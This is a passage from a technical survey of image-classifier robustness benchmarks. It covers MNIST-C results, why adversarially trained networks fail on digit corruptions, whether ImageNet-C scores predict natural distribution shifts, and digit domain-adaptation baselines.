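| Clean | 99.22 | 98.99 | 99.39 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 97.34 | 98.27 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
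| Dotted line | 98.09 | 98.46 | 95.74 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 95.20 | 98.13 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 97.50 | 98.37 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 98.08 | 19.67 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Scaling | 96.01 | 86.19 | 96.26 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 97.10 | 85.45 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 90.63 | 93.54 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
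| Rotation | 93.73 | 91.66 | 93.51 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 82.45 | 90.58 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.19 | 83.83 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 52.14 | 16.31 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 24.39 | 30.30 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 62.81 | 78.47 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 50.24 | 63.73 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
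| Reported mean | 91.21 | 82.46 | 77.60 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |
| Mean over the 15 corruptions | 90.68 | 81.36 | 76.14 | 78.84 | 77.55 | 79.95 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 234 | 531 | 449 | 579 | 497 |

The plain network falls from 99.22 percent on clean digits to a reported mean of 91.21 percent, and every other network does worse. The three adversarially trained networks score between 78.86 and 81.14 percent, so they make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain one. The capsule network scores 77.60 percent and ABS 82.46 percent. Gaps of about nine points or more are far too large to come from sampling error on 10,000 images, but Mu and Gilmer report only one accuracy per network and test set, so we cannot tell how much the results would change with another random seed.

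### Which corruptions drive the averages

Each reported mean averages sixteen accuracies, including the one on clean images. Without the clean row, the plain network's mean is 90.68 percent and its error rate is 9.32 percent, about twelve times its clean error. Removing that row changes the means only slightly and does not change the order of the six networks.

Translation and Canny edges together cause about 55 percent of the plain network's errors on corrupted images. On the other thirteen corruptions, its accuracy averages 95.1 percent. Translation probably does so much damage because MNIST's makers centred the digits, so the network was never trained on one near the edge of the frame. Canny edges turns each pen stroke into a pair of thin lines, and MNIST has no digits drawn that way. The plain network's accuracy falls by nine points on average across the corruptions, but few individual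 corruptions cause a drop close to that size.

The three adversarially trained networks are less accurate than the plain network overall, almost entirely because of impulse noise, brightness, stripe, fog and zigzag. On those five corruptions, the plain network averages 93.5 percent and the other three average 54.5 to 60.4 percent. On the remaining ten, the adversarially trained networks do about as well as the plain one, averaging 88.3, 89.1 and 89.7 percent against its 89.3 percent. All three beat it on Canny edges by at least twelve percentage points.

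A single corruption has even more influence on relative mCE. Brightness raises the error of Wang and Yu's PGD network by 88.09 points and the plain network's by 1.90, a ratio of 46. That ratio accounts for about 53 percent of the PGD network's score of 579. Without brightness, the score would be 289. Dividing the PGD network's total loss over all fifteen corruptions by the plain network's would give 245. The PGD network does fail severely on brightness, where its accuracy of 10.36 percent is about what guessing would achieve. But a score of 579 doesn't mean that it loses nearly six times as much accuracy as the baseline on a typical corruption.

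The two summaries also rank the networks differently. The capsule network is last by mean accuracy, whereas Wang and Yu's PGD network is last by relative mCE. Madry's network and the GAN-trained one also swap places. The rows of the table are more informative than either summary because there are only fifteen corruptions and they are so uneven.

### Thresholding and the failure of adversarial training

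Mu and Gilmer attribute the adversarially trained networks' poor scores to the fact that nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82 percent of pixels lie near 0 (black) and 8 percent near 1 (white). An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. A network can therefore undo the attack by thresholding each pixel at 0.5.

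Madry and his co-authors found something close to this when they inspected their own network. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter responds to individual pixels rather than to strokes or corners. It computes $\max(0, \alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel value $x$, which is zero until $x$ passes the threshold $\beta/\alpha$. A pixel that starts more than $\varepsilon$ below the threshold cannot affect the filter's output, whatever the attacker does to it. The three filters produced three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. The network learned to do this through adversarial training.

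Thresholding alone gives much of the same protection. Schott and his co-authors took an ordinary convolutional network and rounded every input pixel to 0 or 1 in both training and testing. Its clean accuracy was 98.5 percent, against 99.1 percent for an unmodified network. Under their strongest combination of attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, accuracy was 64 percent for the rounded network, 88 percent for Madry's and 0 percent for the unmodified one. The median change needed to fool the network was 0.34 per pixel for both the rounded network and Madry's. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports similar robustness from rounding the inputs, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) finds that a thresholding layer gives nearly the best known robustness at the smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

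In the one contrary experiment, Madry and his co-authors tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. They copied several features at once and give few details, so it is hard to say what went wrong. The three successful experiments with rounding and thresholding are stronger evidence because they agree.

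A threshold stops helping once a corruption pushes pixels across it. If fog or extra brightness lifts the black background above the threshold, a thresholding network treats both background and digit as white. This is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of Wang and Yu's PGD network on brightness. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates a related weakness with pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding, so a thresholding network has to give both the same label.

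The explanation is less convincing for some other results. Schott and his co-authors measured how many randomly chosen pixels they had to turn black or white before a network failed, which is essentially impulse noise. The median was 44 pixels for the unmodified network and only 13.5 for Madry's, in line with the poor impulse-noise scores on MNIST-C a year later. But the network with rounded inputs also withstood 44 pixels. Rounding alone evidently doesn't cause that weakness, so adversarial training must have changed something else too. The capsule network also fits the explanation poorly, because it scores below 20 percent on brightness and fog without adversarial training.

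Running the network with rounded inputs on MNIST-C would test this directly. If thresholding is the cause, this network should fail on brightness and fog much as Madry's does. Mu and Gilmer did not try this, although it would take only minutes of computing. Until someone does, thresholding remains a plausible but incomplete explanation of these networks' MNIST-C scores, though it is well supported as an explanation of how they resist small attacks on MNIST.

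Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training dramatically improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the opposite of its effect on MNIST-C. They find the contrast unsurprising given how MNIST's pixels are distributed. Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so a network can't threshold them without losing much of the picture. Adversarial training therefore doesn't harm robustness to corruption in general, but the digit results do show that resistance to small adversarial changes does not guarantee resistance to other changes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that, conversely, features that a tiny adversarial change can upset are not necessarily brittle under other shifts, and examines this using MedMNIST-C, a set of corrupted medical images.

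### Training on the test corruptions

An obvious remedy is to add corrupted images to the training data. Mu and Gilmer tested how far this helps by training the plain network on clean MNIST until it converged and then continuing on corrupted images. They did this in three ways, and tested each corruption separately:

| Corruptions in training | Reported mean | Mean over the 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
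| None | 91.21 | 90.68 |
| All 31 except the tested one | 92.58 | 92.15 |
| All 31 | 97.60 | 97.50 |
| Only the tested one | 99.15 | 99.13 |

When the network is trained only on the corruption it is tested on, its accuracy is almost as high as on clean digits. The lowest result is 98.58 percent, for glass blur. This is evidence that the corruptions leave the digits identifiable, at least to a network, which may use traces that people cannot see. It also rules out the architecture as the main cause of the failures, because the same small network correctly classifies 56 percent of translated digits after training on clean digits and 99 percent after training on translated ones.

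Training on thirty other corruptions helps far less. Mean accuracy over the fifteen tested corruptions rises by only 1.5 points, and the gain comes entirely from translation. Accuracy on translation rises from 56.33 to 87.39 percent, presumably because several of the thirty training corruptions also move or distort the strokes. Mean accuracy on the other fourteen tested corruptions falls slightly, from 93.1 to 92.5 percent. Accuracy improves by four to seven points on fog, zigzag and Canny edges, but drops from 96.01 to 85.40 percent on scaling and from 91.47 to 75.36 percent on stripe.

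This test is also lenient, because many of the 31 corruptions are similar to one another. A network trained without shot noise still trains on speckle noise, and one trained without the zigzag still trains on straight and dotted lines. A corruption unlike any in training would presumably be harder.

Mu and Gilmer conclude that training on the benchmark's corruptions defeats its purpose. A network trained on all 31 corruptions scores 97.60 percent, but this is in-distribution accuracy on a broader mixture of images, and is weak evidence of how the network would handle a corruption left out of the mixture. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar gain from training on one strong blur. Without blurred training images, accuracy on blurred test images was about 20 percent, and blurring 10 to 20 percent of the training images raised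 it above 80 percent. The gain applies to the blur used in training, and a high proportion of strongly blurred training images lowered accuracy on sharp ones.

Partial overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions is harder to spot. Many researchers routinely shift or rotate their training images, and MNIST-C includes both changes. If random shifts raised translation accuracy to the 99.07 percent that Mu and Gilmer reached by training on translated images, and changed nothing else, the mean over the fifteen corruptions would rise by 2.8 points, nearly twice the gain from training on thirty other corruptions. A comparison between two methods is therefore fair only if both use the same augmentations, and the results should separately show the corruptions those augmentations cover.

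The distributed versions of MNIST-C make it easy to train on the same corruptions used for testing. TensorFlow's *mnist_corrupted* describes the dataset as corrupted test images but also supplies 60,000 corrupted training images for each corruption. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc* also has a training split, plus a third split called "leftovers". The dataset record for *MNIST-C* (2019) uses the same word for the sixteen corruptions that Mu and Gilmer did not select. Those sixteen are a more defensible choice for training than the fifteen, though they include some that closely resemble test corruptions.

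### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the corrupted digits as a quick check on new methods. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) uses them to compare ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025), which is about adapting a model to new data, includes zigzags, stripes and Canny edges among its corruptions. The scoring method is used more widely than the digits. For example, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a relative corruption error for models that match images with text.

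*uTHCD-C* (2026) applies the approach to handwritten Tamil characters, with ten corruptions at five severities. This improves on MNIST-C's single severity because it shows whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as a corruption worsens. The models are pretrained on ImageNet, and the paper reports clean accuracy separately from the corruption score. The dataset also has a split in which no writer appears in both the training and test data.

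Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, reports results on a different dataset from Mu and Gilmer's, also called "MNIST-C". Zhang applied the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C to MNIST at five severities, which gives 75 test sets. Only six of the fifteen (shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness) are also in Mu and Gilmer's set. Translation, the most damaging corruption for Mu and Gilmer's plain network, is missing. Zhang's baseline is AlexNet, an older convolutional network, rather than Mu and Gilmer's small one. Scores from the two papers are not comparable, even though the dataset and the metric have the same names.

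Zhang's results also show the limits of relative mCE for comparing models with very different clean accuracy. RECAP feeds the image into a fixed, random recurrent network and matches the response against a learned template for each digit. It has the best relative mCE of the five models, 34.1, but misclassifies 11.7 percent of clean digits. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, misclassifies only 0.9 percent of clean digits but has a relative mCE of 99.9. RECAP loses less accuracy under corruption but starts nearly eleven points behind, so relative mCE alone can't establish which model classifies more corrupted digits correctly. Zhang acknowledges the trade-off with clean accuracy. A more informative comparison is with a conventional linear readout on the same random network, which had a lower clean error, 6.3 percent, but a worse relative mCE, 55.0.

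Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) use the corruptions to create noisy labels in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They corrupt an image, have four classifiers label it, and record the label from one classifier, chosen at random. On MNIST this gave 30 noisy datasets with noise rates from 5.9 to 71.5 percent. Increasing brightness shifted many of the labels to 8, whereas on CIFAR-10 it barely changed how often each label occurred. The same corruption can thus affect digits and photographs quite differently, as adversarial training did.

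Their examples also show that strong corruption can break semantic invariance. As impulse noise grows stronger, it fills the gaps in a 5 until the image looks like an 8, and shot noise can close the top of a 4 so that it resembles a 9. Severity therefore has an upper limit, beyond which a person would make the same mistake as a classifier that answers "8". These examples do not show that labels in MNIST-C are wrong, because Islam and his co-authors varied the severity, which Mu and Gilmer's released dataset holds fixed.

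## Whether corruption scores predict performance on natural shifts

People who deploy an image classifier usually want to know how it will perform on images from a new camera, country or year. A corruption score, which measures performance on synthetic changes such as simulated fog, helps them only if it also predicts performance on these natural shifts. Researchers have tested this mainly on photographs, using ImageNet-C, the benchmark on which Mu and Gilmer modelled MNIST-C. Corruption scores tracked some natural shifts, such as real blur, fairly well and others hardly at all.

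### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the reporting practice that MNIST-C and other corruption benchmarks adapted. They applied fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
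- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital changes: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 test sets. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the CIFAR-10 test images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the baseline and divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. With $E_{s,c}^f$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error (mCE) is

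$$\text{mCE}^f = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes about three-quarters as many errors on a typical corruption. But it also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. ResNet-50 gets 105.0 on the relative version of the score, which subtracts clean error first, making it slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

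Hendrycks and Dietterich also say that researchers should not train on the fifteen test corruptions, and that anyone who does must say so. Any other training data is allowed, including images that have been cropped, mirrored or distorted in other ways. For tuning, they supply four additional corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). They cite earlier work in which training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds.

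Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better scores "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. That is a large inference, because they define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions drawn as often as they occur in the real world, but the benchmark weights all fifteen types equally, even though frost on the lens is rarer than JPEG compression. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark also omits occlusions, rotations and translations. On MNIST-C, translation harmed the plain network more than any other corruption.

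### Corruptions against natural shifts in 204 models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested directly whether corruption scores predict performance on natural shifts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone created it by altering existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified. Their tests include seven natural shifts.

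A simple comparison of accuracies would mislead, because models that do better on ordinary photographs also tend to do better on shifted ones. Suppose one model falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift and another falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. Taori and his co-authors therefore fitted a trend to 78 models trained in the ordinary way. The trend, $\beta$, gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

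$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

They then computed $\rho$ for corruptions and for each natural shift, excluded the ordinary models, and correlated the corruption values with those for each shift. The table gives the results for average accuracy over all corruptions.

| Natural shift | Test images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure | 0.25 |
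| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single video frames from YouTube | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | The hardest of several near-identical frames | 0.65 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | The hardest of several near-identical frames | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 0.02 |

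A slightly different calculation in the same paper gives 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and -0.01 for ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues conclude that corruption robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. This is clearly right for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between models. The conclusion seems too strong for the video frames, where a correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42 percent. Blur and compression are common in video, so the frames may look more like corrupted photographs.

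The correlation also varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, natural robustness has a correlation of 0.80 with robustness to JPEG compression but about -0.61 with robustness to contrast changes. Adversarially trained networks may explain much of this difference, because they score 6.7 points above the trend on these frames on average but handle contrast changes badly. Even so, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average, because it reduced their standard accuracy so much.

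A correlation does not show that making a model robust to a corruption would make it robust to the natural shift. Taori and his co-authors had one model that could test this, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. When they altered the saturation of the test images, it lost only 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

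Training on much more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on 300 times as many images as the standard models, scored slightly below the trend.

### Natural shifts on which altered training images helped

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these findings. They collected four new datasets of natural shifts and trained networks with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Their main methods, neither of which uses the ImageNet-C corruptions, were AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix layers simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each image through a second network while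 randomly distorting that network's weights and internal signals.

The clearest gain came on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A plain ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9 percent of them. With both augmentations, the error fell to 53.2 percent. Error on ordinary photographs of the same classes went from 7.9 to 8.0 percent, so better standard accuracy can't explain the improvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

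Augmentation did little for the other two datasets. One has pictures of shop fronts from Google StreetView. A network trained on shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada misclassified 27.2 percent of new shops from those countries and 56.7 percent of shops in France. With four augmentations, the error on French shops ranged from 55.4 to 59.3 percent. The other dataset has photographs of clothing with changed size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion. Augmentation raised the average precision score on these from 55.1 to at most 57.3, about as much as it did on the unshifted test set.

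Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their collection. They confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet-50 with both augmentations beat the trend by 10.2 points, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training.

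The two groups disagree mainly about which natural shifts should represent the rest, and hardly at all about the measurements. The success on ImageNet-R is enough to refute the claim that gains on synthetic corruptions never carry over. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", which their own results on French shop fronts contradict.

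Much of the apparent shift in ImageNetV2 may also come from how its images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which accuracy falls by an estimated 3.6 percent, rather than 11 to 14, after correction for biases in that selection. If so, the weak correlation on ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against corruption benchmarks than it first appears, but this would not explain the near-zero correlation on ObjectNet.

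### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest why gains carry over to some shifts and not others. They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, in which networks trained with geometric augmentations did much better on motion blur than a plain network, though none had trained on it. Colour augmentations gave no benefit. The augmentation procedure overlays altered copies of an image, and several copies shifted sideways look a lot like motion blur. A researcher could therefore follow the rule against training on test corruptions and still train on something very similar to one.

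To measure closeness, Mintun and his co-authors describe each alteration by the average change it makes to the last hidden layer of a plainly trained network. They then sample 100,000 alterations from an augmentation scheme and record the distance from the corruption to the nearest one:

$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

Here $A$ is the sample of augmentations, $f(a)$ is the average change that augmentation $a$ causes, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. They use the minimum rather than the average because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

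One study trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between images.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built thirty new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities so that a plain ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets, and they fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives the error rates in percent, and the gains, in percentage points, are calculated from them.

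| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. It ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions it keeps only one-eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps about 60 percent. The gains in the last row are less exact because they come from a ready-made network with different training settings. Mintun and his colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Their error on the dissimilar corruptions ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than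 on ImageNet-C. Since these models did not consistently do worse, the dissimilar corruptions are not simply harder.

Even the remaining gains can depend on one or two corruptions. If two of the ten corruptions, a speckle-like noise and a checkerboard, were left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3 and 57.2 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for plain training.

Mintun et al. suggest an explanation for the conflict between Taori's results and Hendrycks's: training on altered images helps with a natural shift if the shift looks like the alterations. Such training should therefore help with real blur, which resembles programmed blur, but not with French architecture, which doesn't resemble the effect of any filter. This is the most convincing explanation available, though they did not test it on natural images, and their distance measure fails on some corruptions.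 It also fits Mu and Gilmer's finding that training on thirty other corruptions helped mainly with translation.

### Benchmarks built from shifts met in deployment

Another response is to collect real shifts rather than rely on programmed ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the shift comes from the application itself. One has tissue slides from five hospitals, and the classifier must find tumours in slides from a hospital it did not train on. Another has animal photographs from 323 camera traps, with different cameras for training and testing. The others include satellite images, product reviews, molecules and computer code.

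WILDS collects ten datasets, chosen with advice from specialists in each field. Each shift had to cause a large drop in performance, reflect a real use, and be solvable in principle. To make the shifts solvable, every dataset includes training data from several labelled domains, so that a method has some chance of learning what stays the same between them. In one dataset, a satellite-image classifier identified land use correctly in 55.3 percent of test images from the Americas but 32.8 percent of those from Africa. On all ten datasets, ordinary training gave much lower performance out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap.

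Koh and colleagues want their work to complement benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and Colored MNIST. They consider these datasets important for systematic studies, because each isolates one well-defined change, but unlikely to reflect the shifts that occur in real deployments. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

WILDS does not isolate one change at a time. Two hospitals may differ at once in their patients, their scanners and the way they prepare slides. If a classifier fails at the new hospital, the score alone does not reveal which difference caused the failure, and no one can change only the staining and run the test again, as an experimenter can with blur. WILDS also can't show how often real shifts do harm, because it leaves out those that were examined and found harmless, including driving scenes from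 different locations and restaurant-style reviews by different users.

### Models trained on web-scale data

All 204 models in Taori's comparison date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet. The weak correlations therefore may not hold for today's vision and vision-language models, which are trained on far more images.

Models pretrained on web images may have already seen the kinds of images used to test them. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2 percent, against 57.5 percent for the same network without that pretraining. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so the network may have seen renditions before. In a better-controlled comparison, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9 to 62.8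 percent. The same doubt applies to corruptions, since photographs from the web are often blurred, dark or heavily compressed. If a developer does not disclose the training data, nobody else can check whether the model follows the rule against training on the test corruptions.

Corruption benchmarks remain in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant direction in work on corruption robustness and credits it with consistent improvements. These improvements don't show whether corruption scores now predict natural robustness any better. Testing that requires measuring both on the same current models and correcting for clean accuracy, as Taori and his co-authors did. Until someone does this, it would be unsafe to assume either that the old correlations still hold or that scale has made them irrelevant.

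### What a corruption score should report

As with MNIST-C, a report should give the result for each corruption as well as the mean. On Mintun's dissimilar set, training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by little more than 2 points on dark sparkles. A user whose camera produces one of these faults needs the result for that fault, because the mean would mislead them.

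Severity matters for the same reason. Suppose two classifiers both average 40 percent error over five severities. One could stay between 38 and 42 percent, while the other could rise from 5 percent at the mildest level to 80 percent at the strongest. The second is far better for someone whose images are only slightly degraded. The report should also state how the corrupted images were stored. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute theirs as JPEG files, which adds a little compression to every corruption. In Taori's data, robustness to brightness changes correlates with robustness on ObjectNet at 0.48 when measured on those files, and at 0.11 when the corruption is applied in memory.

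Clean accuracy has to appear next to the corruption score because the two can pull in opposite directions. In Taori's results, a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images classifies 60.2 percent of clean photographs and 39.4 percent of corrupted ones correctly. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, manages 71.9 and 34.0 percent. The stylized network wins on corruption, but if $q$ is the share of corrupted images in use, it is the better choice overall only when

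$$60.2(1-q) + 39.4q > 71.9(1-q) + 34.0q$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 68 percent. Few applications have images that bad.

Finally, a report should list every augmentation used in training, including routine ones such as cropping, and identify which test corruptions they resemble. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers also need some corruptions that they never look at during development, because augmentations act as training data for robustness, corruptions act as test data, and both sets are tiny. The four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C don't work for this because they are too similar to the other fifteen. Mu and Gilmer's sixteen leftover corruptions have the same weakness, so a convincing test of general robustness on digits would need new ones.

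## Training on one digit collection and testing on another

Digit benchmarks can include natural shifts as well as programmed ones, because several groups have collected digits from different sources. A researcher can train a classifier on one collection and test it on another to measure how much accuracy drops when the source changes. Such pairs became a standard test for domain adaptation, the adjustment of a model to a new source of data. They also show how a shift can produce wrong labels when a model trained on one collection labels the images in another.

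### USPS, SVHN and MNIST-M

Researchers most often pair MNIST with three other collections:

- USPS contains scanned handwritten digits from US mail. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) gives the usual split as 7,291 training and 2,007 test images.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of house numbers, cropped from Google Street View. Several digits may appear in one image, as *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) points out.
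- MNIST-M blends MNIST digits with photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, took a random patch of a colour photograph for each digit and computed $|I^1 - I^2|$, the absolute difference between the two images, at every pixel and colour channel. The photograph stays as it was around the digit and has its colours inverted along the strokes.

The shifts between MNIST, USPS and SVHN are natural, since nobody altered the images to create them. The shift from MNIST to MNIST-M is artificial, because Ganin and Lempitsky made MNIST-M by altering MNIST images. They also generated about 500,000 synthetic images of numbers from Windows fonts to imitate SVHN, so training on those and testing on SVHN involves a shift from synthetic images to real ones.

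Several things change at once between MNIST and SVHN, as they do between the hospitals in WILDS. SVHN's numerals are manufactured rather than handwritten, its images are in colour rather than grey, and its backgrounds contain brickwork and neighbouring digits, whereas MNIST's are empty.

### Accuracy without adaptation

In *Generative Pseudo-label Refinement for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), Morerio, Volpi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on one digit collection and tested them on another, for five such pairs. The table gives their accuracies in percent, and the range when baselines are added from Ganin's papers, from *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2021) and from *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018).

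| Training → test | Morerio and colleagues | Range | Trained on the test collection's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 78.3 | 78.3–82.2 | 99.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 61.2 | 57.1–69.6 | 99.2 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 68.2 | 54.9–68.2 | 99.2 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 54.8 | 52.3–63.6 | 96.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 31.4 | about 25–31.4 | 91.3 |

Baselines for the same pair of collections differ by up to 13 points. Papers use different networks and different amounts of data. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), for example, follows a protocol that samples only 2,000 MNIST and 1,800 USPS images, whereas other papers use the full training sets. A ten-point gain over one paper's baseline may therefore be no gain over another's.

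A network trained on SVHN correctly classifies about two-thirds of MNIST digits, but one trained on MNIST correctly classifies less than a third of SVHN digits. Ganin and Lempitsky attribute this to SVHN's greater diversity. A network trained on SVHN's house numbers has to recognize digits whatever their colour, background or neighbours, and a lone white digit on black is an easy case. A network trained on MNIST can use the black background and centred digit, which street photographs may lack.

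They support this by plotting the features that each network computes. The MNIST-trained network puts the two collections in clearly separate regions, while the SVHN-trained network mixes them much more. The plots fit the explanation but do not test it. An adaptation method by French and colleagues, whose results appear in the 2018 survey, provides better evidence. It scored 37.5 percent when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, and 97.0 percent after they tuned the image augmentation to match SVHN's pixel intensities. For that method at least, missing variety in brightness and contrast was most of the problem. The tuning required knowing what the target images look like, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on an unfamiliar target.

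### Domain-adversarial training

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the researcher has labelled images from one collection, the source, and unlabelled images from another, the target. The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, which is meant to produce features that identify the digit but not the collection it came from. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the method, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it further.

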